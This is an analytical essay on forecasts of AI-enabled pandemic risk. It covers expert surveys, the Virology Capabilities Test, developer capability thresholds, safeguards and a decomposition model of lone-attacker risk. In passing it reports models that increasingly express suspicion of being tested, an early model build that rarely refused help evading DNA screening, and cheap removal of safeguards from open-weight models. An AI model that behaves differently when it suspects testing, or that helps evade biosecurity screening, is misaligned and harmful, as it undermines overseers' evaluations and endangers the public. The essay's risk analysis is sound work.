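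Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert sees a 10% chance of fast AI progress, which would bring a 2% risk in 2028, and a 90% chance of slow progress, which would bring a 0.1% risk. The overall risk is 0.29%. The expert also thinks that AI has a 70% chance of passing the test if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. A pass would raise the probability of fast progress to about 72%, so the risk given a pass is about 1.47%. That is five times the overall risk, even though the skill that the test measures has no effect on the risk in this example. A law that stopped models from answering virology questions would not reduce the risk, which depends on the pace of AI progress and is twenty times higher if progress is fast. A government can't use the survey answers to decide whether to worry about virology skill or the pace of progress, because the answers would look the same if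 virology skill caused the whole increase.

For the same reason, the increases for different capabilities can't be multiplied together. An expert who has raised an estimate fivefold because of one test result has little reason to raise it fivefold again because of another if the expert learns mostly the same thing about AI from both. To estimate the effect of a single capability, FRI would have had to ask the experts to compare two worlds with the same laws, laboratories and attackers that differed only in what the model could do.

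### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at SecureBio and a co-author of the FRI study, told TIME that safety experts have long regarded troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. Biologists have been able to modify viruses for years, but an amateur is much more likely to get stuck when an experiment fails and nobody experienced is there to explain why.

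Many biology benchmarks mainly test facts that anyone could look up. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Epoch AI considers the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk because it targets tacit knowledge. It is therefore a reasonable test to ask a forecasting panel about.

It is still a written test, so whoever wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong, picked out the relevant details and listed some possible answers. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that alone, and may not realise that an experiment has failed. The test also leaves out manual skill, equipment, materials, money and the need to keep the work secret for months. It compares a model with virologists, but the risk from unskilled attackers depends on how much better a novice does with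 the model than without it.

### A threshold that AI passed years early

Most of the experts FRI surveyed expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought that AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. TIME reports that the participants didn't know Donoughe was testing AI systems on the VCT. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the comparison with virologists because the survey had found that matching the team would matter so much. They think that models have probably reached a second of the thirteen capabilities, a strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

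These dates are among the few survey answers that anyone can check, and the panel got the clearest one wrong by at least five years. The error undermines the 0.3% estimate, because the unconditional risk in the formula above depends on the chance of a pass, and experts who expected one in the 2030s must have thought a pass by early 2026 unlikely. If they had known it was coming, they would have had to estimate something near 1.5% to be consistent with their other answers. The error doesn't directly discredit the 1.5% itself, since an expert can be right about what would follow from a pass without knowing when it will come.

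TIME's article took roughly this step when it opened by suggesting that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. That goes too far, partly because the forecasts were for 2028 and partly because the experts may have misjudged the test as well as the technology. Someone who didn't expect a model to pass until the 2030s may have thought that the questions required deep practical competence. If a model can answer them without it, a pass shows less ability than that person assumed, and the 1.5% forecast should be lower.

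FRI's later survey gives some support to this reading. FRI ran it months after the o3 result became public, and the median was still 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damages. But the panel was different, so the survey doesn't show whether any of the original 46 experts changed their minds. FRI told TIME in 2025 that it planned to ask the same experts again, which would be a much better test.

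Righetti's separate model of lone attackers also shows the yearly risk rising several-fold with AI help, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Righetti co-wrote the FRI study and FRI helped run a survey for the model. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, made a more modest claim to TIME, that "near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk". The FRI study supports that claim as a description of what most of its panel believed, but it gives much weaker support for a fivefold increase.

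### How much safeguards would help

For the influenza scenario, FRI asked the experts how much two sets of measures would reduce the risk. In the first, AI companies would have to keep their most capable models proprietary, by not releasing the model weights, and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. In the second, major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. If an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, those figures imply at least 1,250 and 400 expected deaths a year.

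AI added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline in this scenario, and the measures removed 0.85, so they seem to cancel about nine-tenths of the increase. This slightly overstates their effect on AI-related risk, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI and so lower the 0.3% baseline. If screening alone cut that baseline to 0.2%, for example, the AI-related risk left after both measures would be 0.2 points instead of 0.1.

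The 0.4% forecast also depends on policies that were not in force when the experts answered. TIME reported in 2025 that DNA synthesis companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences they received. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download them and, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes, adapt them in private, outside any regulatory regime. A government that required all new models to be proprietary could not recall the copies already on people's computers. The forecast is therefore most relevant if governments act before a dangerous model's weights are public, and gives little guidance on what the same laws would achieve afterwards.

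### Why a panel of 272 AI experts gave much higher numbers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 areas of AI risk over three Delphi rounds in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts judged how severe the harm from each would be over the next five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 18 of the 24 areas if governments and companies carried on as before. For the area that includes biological weapons, the average was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. It fell to 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. An Axios article about bioweapons quotes figures from the study that cover much more than biology.

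| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters | 272 AI experts, who estimated severity only for risks in their own fields |
| Event | Human-caused epidemic, with or without AI | Harm from the use of AI in cyberattacks or weapons of any kind |
| Threshold | More than 100,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society |
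| Period | 2028 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Reported figure | Median | Mean |
| Result | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches the top team on the VCT | 21.0%, or 12% with pragmatic mitigations |

The AI experts' figure is 70 times the biologists', partly because it covers five years rather than one. A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, which reduces the gap to a factor of 14. The AI experts also answered after o3 had matched the virologists, so the right comparison may be with FRI's conditional figure of 1.5% a year. That would make the five-year risk 7.3% and the gap threefold, assuming the disputed 1.5% is correct.

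The AI experts' survey sets its threshold for catastrophe at 1 million deaths, which is stricter than FRI's 100,000 and by itself should make the AI experts' figure lower. But an event also counts as catastrophic if it costs more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might do without killing anyone. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths implies $100,000 per death. FRI's later survey treated $1 trillion as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $10 million per death. By that standard, the financial threshold in the AI experts' survey is a hundred times too low for its death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to quantify.

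The breadth of the category could explain the rest. It covers malware, autonomous weapons and chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as biological ones. If the biological part has a five-year risk of 7.3% and the other parts are independent of it, their combined risk would have to be about 15% to bring the total to 21%. If the biological risk is only 1.5%, the combined risk of the other parts would have to be about 20%. Neither number is absurd for all cyberattacks and non-biological weapons together, given the $100 billion threshold. The two panels could therefore have produced these results even if they agreed completely about epidemics.

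Differences in method probably widened the gap further. One figure is a mean, which a few very worried experts can raise, and the other is a median. The AI experts also had to divide their probability among five levels of severity. People who divide probability among a list of options tend to favour equal shares, which here would be 20% each. This might help explain why all 24 risks, however different, had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5% even with mitigations.

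The choice of experts is harder to assess. People who specialise in a risk may well think it more serious than others do, and these experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own fields. That can't fully explain the result for weapons and cyberattacks, because when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list, 26.8% included that category, more than chose any other. But the study recruited its panel for expertise in AI, and those experts may not know how hard it is to start an epidemic.

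Saeri and colleagues describe their results as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and warn against combining the 24 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. The categories overlap, so an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", which scored 21.5%. The study gives no separate probability for biology, and the published figures barely limit how much of the 21% it could account for.

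## When will AI help skilled attackers, and when could it carry unskilled ones?

Forecasts of biological risk for 2028 depend on which AI systems attackers can use by then, and expert predictions of when one capability would arrive have already been wrong by at least five years. To estimate when a period of risk could begin, a forecaster has to define the AI capability that would create the risk, choose a measurable indicator of that capability, extrapolate the indicator, and add the time attackers need to get the system and use it.

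Which AI capabilities matter depends on the kind of attacker. Righetti considers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today, and proposes AI capabilities that would indicate that these barriers are weakening. Anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis, so a date estimated for lone attackers doesn't apply to a government laboratory.

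The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "capability threshold" to mean a specific ability that may create unacceptable risk without mitigation. A risk threshold limits the risk itself, for example to a stated yearly probability of 100,000 deaths. Developers can test a model for an ability, but nobody can measure that probability, so forecasts that give dates usually refer to capabilities.

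The delays can matter as much as the capability date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's private model reaches the capability threshold in January 2027, a model anyone can download matches it six months later, and an attacker then needs a year of planning and laboratory work. The risk rises in July 2028. If each delay could be half or twice as long, that date could fall anywhere from October 2027 to January 2030, even if the forecaster got the capability date right. FRI's conditional forecast of 1.5% already allows almost two years for such delays, so applying it from the day a model passes the test ignores them.

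### What the developers' thresholds cover

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of engineering or making a dangerous agent without human help.

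Anthropic's equivalents are CB-1 and CB-2, formerly CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests and safeguards, defines both. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

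Roughly, High and CB-1 concern novices, while Critical and CB-2 concern experts, but the fit is poor in several places. The "novice" in both schemes has some technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Meaningful help is also far less than an unskilled person would need to carry out an attack from start to finish. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. A model can therefore reach CB-1 while a novice who uses it still has almost no chance of causing an epidemic.

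The upper thresholds can also apply when AI helps people who aren't experts. A model that ran a laboratory by itself would be Critical even if it made only a known agent, and the person who benefited most might be a novice with money. The old CBRN-4 threshold covered substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams. CB-2 is about replacing rare talent, so it also fits a group of ordinary biologists without a leading specialist. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A forecast of when a model will cross "the threshold" can therefore turn out right or wrong because the company changed the definition.

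### A forecast of four thresholds

A forecast posted on the LessWrong forum in 2025 separates the attacker's skill from the novelty of the weapon, which gives four thresholds instead of two. It defines "basic" help as assistance in acquiring and using a weapon without advanced research, and "advanced" help as assistance with the research a new weapon would require.

| Type of help | Forecast date | Nearest developer threshold | Developers' position in late 2026 |
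|---|---|---|---|
| Basic help for experts | Already present in 2025 | None | OpenAI reported some help with planning in April 2025 |
| Basic help for novices | Late 2025 | High, CB-1 | Both companies judge that their newest models reach it |
| Advanced help for experts | Late 2026 | Critical, CB-2 | Neither company judges that a released model reaches it |
| Advanced help for novices | Early 2028 | None, though automation under Critical comes close | No claim that any model reaches it |

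The first date had the best support. OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on the VCT, biologists were already using chatbots in their work, and OpenAI had reported that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. This evidence doesn't show how much AI would raise an expert's chance of success, but the forecaster set a low threshold, counting any help that improved a capable group's chances.

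For novices, the forecaster set a much higher bar but relied on weaker evidence. The suggested sign was a combination of three capabilities from FRI's survey: AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans, and nearly always helps non-experts obtain DNA with dangerous uses. The experts' median estimate of the risk if AI could do all three was 2.3% a year, the highest for any of the capabilities surveyed. Nobody had run the influenza trial with the leading models, so the forecaster relied mainly on developers' statements about their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, and Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 already did. Late 2025 was a reasonable guess at when developers would say that a model could meaningfully help novices, but not at when a tenth of novices would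 succeed in a laboratory.

The 2028 date depends mostly on when the forecaster expects human-level AI, and has little to do with biology. The forecaster imagined an expert virologist guiding a few biology graduates through original research using only telephone calls, emails and video meetings. An AI system that could do this would be close to matching humans in general, so the forecaster placed the threshold shortly before 2028, their median date for human-level AI. The forecaster said that date was too uncertain to specify a month.

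### Do software tasks predict biology?

The forecaster reached the late-2026 date for AI helping experts develop new weapons by extrapolating from a measure of software skills. The forecaster judged that a model that could reliably do a day's expert work could also help experts develop new threats. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every four months. Two doublings would take the 50% horizon past eight hours by April 2026. The 80% horizon had usually been about a quarter as long, so it would reach eight hours after another two doublings, in December.

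The prediction for software was fairly accurate. METR's 2026 time horizon estimates are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March. Models therefore passed eight hours about two months earlier than predicted. Part of the difference is due to a change in measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes, and doubling every four months from there gives 12 hours in March 2026, almost exactly when it happened.

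The December prediction is harder to test because an 80% horizon of eight hours implies a 50% horizon of about 32 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the trend continued after February, models reached 32 hours by about August. But in November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 at High rather than Critical. So models probably reached the software indicator early but, in the developers' judgement, had not yet reached the biological threshold it was supposed to indicate.

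An exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria, suggests why. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model, according to Anthropic passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If a working day is eight hours, that is about seven and a half times as long as the teams took. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. It was very useful for reading literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

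A programmer can find out in seconds whether code works, while a biologist may wait weeks for a result and then not know why an experiment failed. Software companies can also train a model on millions of problems that a computer marks automatically, which is much harder with living material. Task length measures how long a model can keep working without losing track of the task. Research on new threats requires that ability, but it also requires scientific judgement and physical work, so success at eight hours of programming is a poor guide to success at eight hours of experimental biology. The forecaster acknowledged that software measurements were very weak proxies for biological capability, which makes a date as specific as late 2026 hard to defend.

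Whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as "significant" support, which the forecaster never defined. Someone who counts a sevenfold saving in desk research could say the prediction came true on time. Under Anthropic's standard, which requires a model to replace rare talent, the prediction was too early.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

When a developer cannot rule out a capability, either its tests are too weak or the results are too close to a limit. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a weapon scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had set its limit at five times. The group without the model scored 25%, and the research group Epoch AI pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Unless the scale went above 100%, no model could have reached the limit. A score about halfway to a limit whose meaning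 is unclear is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of when a model will have the capability.

The developers' language has since become firmer. Transformer reports that Anthropic applied the same level of protection to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". By September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. OpenAI was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in 2026, but it determined that its GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical label but isn't confident that they don't.

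Even the firmer statements are judgements about what models can do in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities, but none of them involves an untrained person making a weapon. The largest laboratory trial with novices found that AI models from mid-2025 made little difference. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a weapons project or obtained biological materials. Nobody has therefore shown that AI can take an unskilled person through the whole process of making a weapon, though the developers now say that their models could help with part of it.

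The evidence on the upper thresholds is mixed. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, would suggest dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might use. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats (quoted in Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Because the prompts were minimal, the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model with weeks of effort.

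OpenAI also commissioned a test of the automation that Critical describes. The model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI hasn't yet decided how good a result would be concerning, so forecasters have no threshold to extrapolate to. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about CB-2. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached it, but wants Anthropic to explain which higher scores would have changed the decision.

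SecureBio, an outside group that helped to develop the VCT, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes gains on some biological tests and losses on others, with no distinct step change, which gives some reassurance about the pace of progress. But model outputs increasingly express suspicion of being tested, and Anthropic found this more often in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model. Anthropic believes this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A flat test score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that capability has not changed.

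Official reviews have been more cautious than the companies' newest statements, partly because they are older. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, a weaker claim than OpenAI's in November. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing AI tools could design relatively simple biological molecules but not a new virus. Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The Academies' general conclusion about new viruses is therefore out of date, but these viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the result does not show that AI can design a human pathogen.

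### The arithmetic of a window

If the yearly risk is p and each year is independent, the chance of at least one epidemic in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance of a year without an epidemic, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of n years without one. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1.5% becomes about 14%, compared with about 3% for a yearly risk of 0.3%.

If the window opens partway through the forecast period, the calculation uses one annual risk before it opens and another after. Suppose the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3% for the first two years and 1.5% for the next three. The chance of five years without an epidemic is 0.997² × 0.985³, or about 95%, so the five-year risk is about 5%. It would be 1.5% if the window stayed closed and 7.3% if it were open from the start.

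Uncertainty about when the window opens doesn't always change the overall risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to open at the start of year one, year three or year five, and the risks for those dates are 7.3%, 5.0% and 2.7%. The average is 5.0%, the same as if the window were certain to open at the start of year three, because the early date raises the risk by as much as the late date lowers it.

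Early and late errors in the forecast date don't cancel out when the best guess lies beyond the period. Someone who is sure that the window opens in year six gets a five-year risk of 1.5%. Someone who gives equal chances to year three and to some date after year five gets 3.2%. The second estimate is higher because an early opening adds to the risk within the five years, while any opening after year five leaves it at 1.5%. Many forecasters have expected important capabilities in the 2030s, so a planner who uses only their median date, and ignores the chance that it is wrong by several years, will underestimate the risk for the years just ahead.

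These calculations all assume that the 0.3% and 1.5% are correct and that one year's result doesn't change the estimate for the next. But five years without an attack would be some evidence that the yearly risk was low to begin with, and governments would respond to an attack in ways that changed the risk afterwards. The arithmetic is most useful for comparing dates and policies, because the same errors affect both figures being compared.

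### Which window opens first?

The four-threshold forecast puts experts before novices. The developers' thresholds can suggest the opposite order, because the lower levels, High and CB-1, concern novices and models have reached them. The orders differ partly because the tasks differ. Helping a novice make a known weapon may be easier for an AI system than helping an expert invent a new one, but helping an expert make a known weapon should be easier still. Developers have no threshold for that last case, so it never appears in their announcements.

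AI should help skilled attackers with a given task before it can carry unskilled ones through it, because skilled attackers need less help and can recognise bad advice. Expert tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 support this. According to Transformer, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This suggests that some people with training are already asking for relevant help, but it doesn't show that they wanted weapons or that Claude would have made a difference. A company may also find a scientist's precise questions easier to spot than a beginner's vague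 ones.

Novices could account for most of the risk even if AI helps experts first. This could happen if AI slightly raises the chances of success for a few hundred dangerous experts in 2026, then raises them for many thousands of dangerous novices in 2028.

Dividing attackers into skilled and unskilled also leaves out people in the middle. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people make some changes to existing viruses that would otherwise need an expert, although it can't invent viruses from nothing or replace the supply chain. Specialised protein-design software takes considerable expertise to use, whereas people can instruct a general model in ordinary language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes GPT-6 models that design new proteins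 without such software, although specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests. As general models take over more of this work, AI that helps only skilled attackers can gradually come to help less skilled ones too, with no single date for the change.

### How access and defences move the edges

A capable model helps only those attackers who can get access to it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is less restricted. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, which it calls trust-based access, for its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6. Such schemes delay AI help for unskilled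 attackers more than for skilled ones, because a novice will struggle to pass as a research organisation, while a malicious scientist may already work for one.

Safeguard settings also change quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing in November, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust, and most of the requests it now allows are presumably harmless. Still, a forecaster who assumed in July that access would stay the same would have been wrong within weeks.

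Safeguards can also fail by accident. With its outer filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening, which earlier models had refused. OpenAI fixed this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. The outer filters would have protected the public from this fault, but they offer no protection when someone other than the developer runs the model.

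Open-weight models therefore have a large effect on timing. Guerra's team at RAND found that several were quite comparable in capability to the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. If that holds for the relevant biological skills, the access delay is close to zero for anyone with modest technical ability. An open release also affects when the window closes, because nobody can recall the copies and only defences outside the model can then reduce the risk.

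RAND's strategy has four layers: limiting access to dangerous information, keeping the necessary materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to and attributing attacks well enough to deter them. The first layer mostly delays the period when AI could enable an attack. The other three can end that period even after a capable model has become public, and they also work against attackers who don't use AI. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

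In the five-year example, opening the window a year later cuts the risk from 5.0% to 3.8%. Closing it a year earlier has the same effect, since either change leaves two years of high risk instead of three. If nothing ever closes the window, a delay only postpones the high risk, and each year after it opens adds another 1.5%. Access controls therefore help most when governments use the extra time to build the defences that would close the window.

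## How is the yearly risk built up from its parts?

The 0.3% and 1.5% behind those calculations come from FRI's experts, each of whom gave a single overall number. An analyst can instead use decomposition, which means estimating how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die, then multiplying the estimates together. SaferAI does much the same for cyberattacks. Decomposition lets anyone who disputes the result see which estimate they disagree with.

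Righetti's model, which the research nonprofit GovAI published in 2025, builds up the yearly risk of one kind of attack from its parts. In this attack, an individual or a group of up to five people makes and releases a virus without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The release counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. FRI's threshold is ten times higher, but its question covers accidents and every kind of attacker, so the two estimates overlap, but each includes events the other leaves out.

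### Multiplying the numbers

The table shows the central estimates for the first five of the model's six inputs, both today and in a scenario with much more capable AI. "Biology PhDs" are people whose doctorates involved laboratory work, and "science graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
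|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share of those whom nothing else would stop | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try in a given year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| The same, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
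| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Yearly risk, today** | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| **Yearly risk, with AI** | 0.23% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

Of the 150,000 biology PhDs, 20% could make a virus, which leaves 30,000. Police, suppliers and practical problems would stop about a third of them, leaving 19,500. If 0.3 per million of these people try in a given year, they would carry out an attack about once every 170 years. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly risk from this group is 0.12%. Adding the other two groups brings the total to about 0.16%.

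Righetti reports 0.15%, with a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. This differs slightly from the product because it comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from a range, 100,000 times. The study's more detailed section also gives a laboratory success rate of 0.05% for everyone else, half the rate in the summary, and using that rate lowers the product to 0.15%.

One row of the summary table has the wrong label. It describes the percentages (67% for biology PhDs, lower for the other groups) as the share who would be "caught or stopped". The detailed section defines them as success rates, and the totals fit only with that definition. Multiplying the central values then gives about 124,000 people worldwide who could carry out an attack, reasonably close to the 89,000 in the simulation. Treating the percentages as failure rates would give more than 300,000.

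The sixth input is the average death toll of an epidemic, 2.5 million. Multiplying it by 0.16% gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti reports 2,000, the median of the simulated results rather than the mean. The difference matters for the comparison with OpenAI's threshold.

In the AI scenario, a controlled trial has shown that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges would rate as satisfactory. The central values for this scenario give a yearly risk of about 1.13%. Righetti's simulation gives 1.05%, with an interval of 0.15% to 12.75%. In a further scenario, AI also helps discover more dangerous viruses. The simulated risk then rises to 1.3%, and the median estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

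The yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.05% in a scenario that assumes AI makes science graduates eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The model calculates what would follow from that assumption and does not predict whether AI will have this effect. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's risk but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for three-fifths.

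Righetti's estimate leaves unchanged the share of people whom nothing would stop, even though AI would help them plan. Righetti reasons that the people AI newly enables to make a virus would be less exceptional than those who can do it today, and so more likely to make other mistakes, which would roughly cancel the benefit of better plans.

### Where the numbers come from

Of the estimates, the number of people is based on the best data. Righetti starts with American degree statistics, allows for older graduates whose skills are out of date, estimates how many could afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the rest of the world. This gives about 100,000 people with biology PhDs, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

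Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. An earlier panel of 12 experts put it at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. Answers to FRI's survey imply about 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Righetti also used mistakes in other technical work, such as surgery, as a stand-in, which gave 13% and 0.02%. After considering all of these estimates, Righetti made a judgement and chose 20% and 1%.

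Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Past terrorist plots and the FRI survey suggest that about a third of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. As a check, Righetti compared these figures with how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Most of the predicted success among science graduates comes from the few who persist for at least six months, so AI would add a lot of risk only if it helped people succeed before most of them give up.

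The estimate of the share of would-be attackers whom nothing else would stop draws on comparison cases, ranging from plots against American presidents, of which 2 in 32 at least injured the target, to sophisticated heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. In a database of attempts to obtain biological weapons, 10 of 48 individuals succeeded. For the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, Righetti multiplies 40%, 50% and 80% to get 16%, then rounds up to about 20%, which alone raises the final risk by a quarter. Readers can't check this input because it rests mostly on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning as sensitive. The estimated death toll is based on past natural epidemics.

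The share of people who would try is the part with the weakest evidence. Righetti counts roughly two people with science degrees in the past 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or about 0.01 per million a year. Americans plot to kill their president at a rate of about 0.1 per million. The 0.03 used for science graduates lies between these two rates. Answers to the FRI survey ran as high as 100 per million, but Righetti gave them little weight because some seemed unreasonable.

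An appendix gives a much lower rate, one person in a billion a year (0.001 per million), based on the record of incidents and estimates of how many people hold extreme beliefs. If that rate applied to everyone without a biology PhD, and still doubled with AI, the risk would be 0.12% today and 0.28% in the AI scenario. Nobody can measure this rate well, and changing it alone would reduce the effect of AI from sevenfold to a little over twofold.

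The share of people who would try also explains much of the width of the final interval. For biology PhDs, the top of Righetti's 90% range is 2.5 times the bottom for the share whom nothing would stop, 4 times for the chance of an epidemic, 10 times for both the number of people and laboratory success, and 100 times for the share who would try. If the errors are independent and behave as ratios, the yearly risk from this group spans about a 360-fold range. Knowing the exact rate of laboratory success would narrow that only to about 220-fold, while knowing the exact share who would try would narrow it to about 40-fold. Expected deaths are more uncertain still, because the death toll has its own hundredfold range.

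### Capability and willingness

AI could raise both the number of capable people and the share of them who want to attack, and these effects multiply. With the central values, increasing only laboratory success raises the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.68%, and increasing only willingness raises it to 0.20%. The separate increases add up to 0.56 percentage points, but making both changes at once adds 0.97 points, because the people AI newly made capable are also twice as likely to try.

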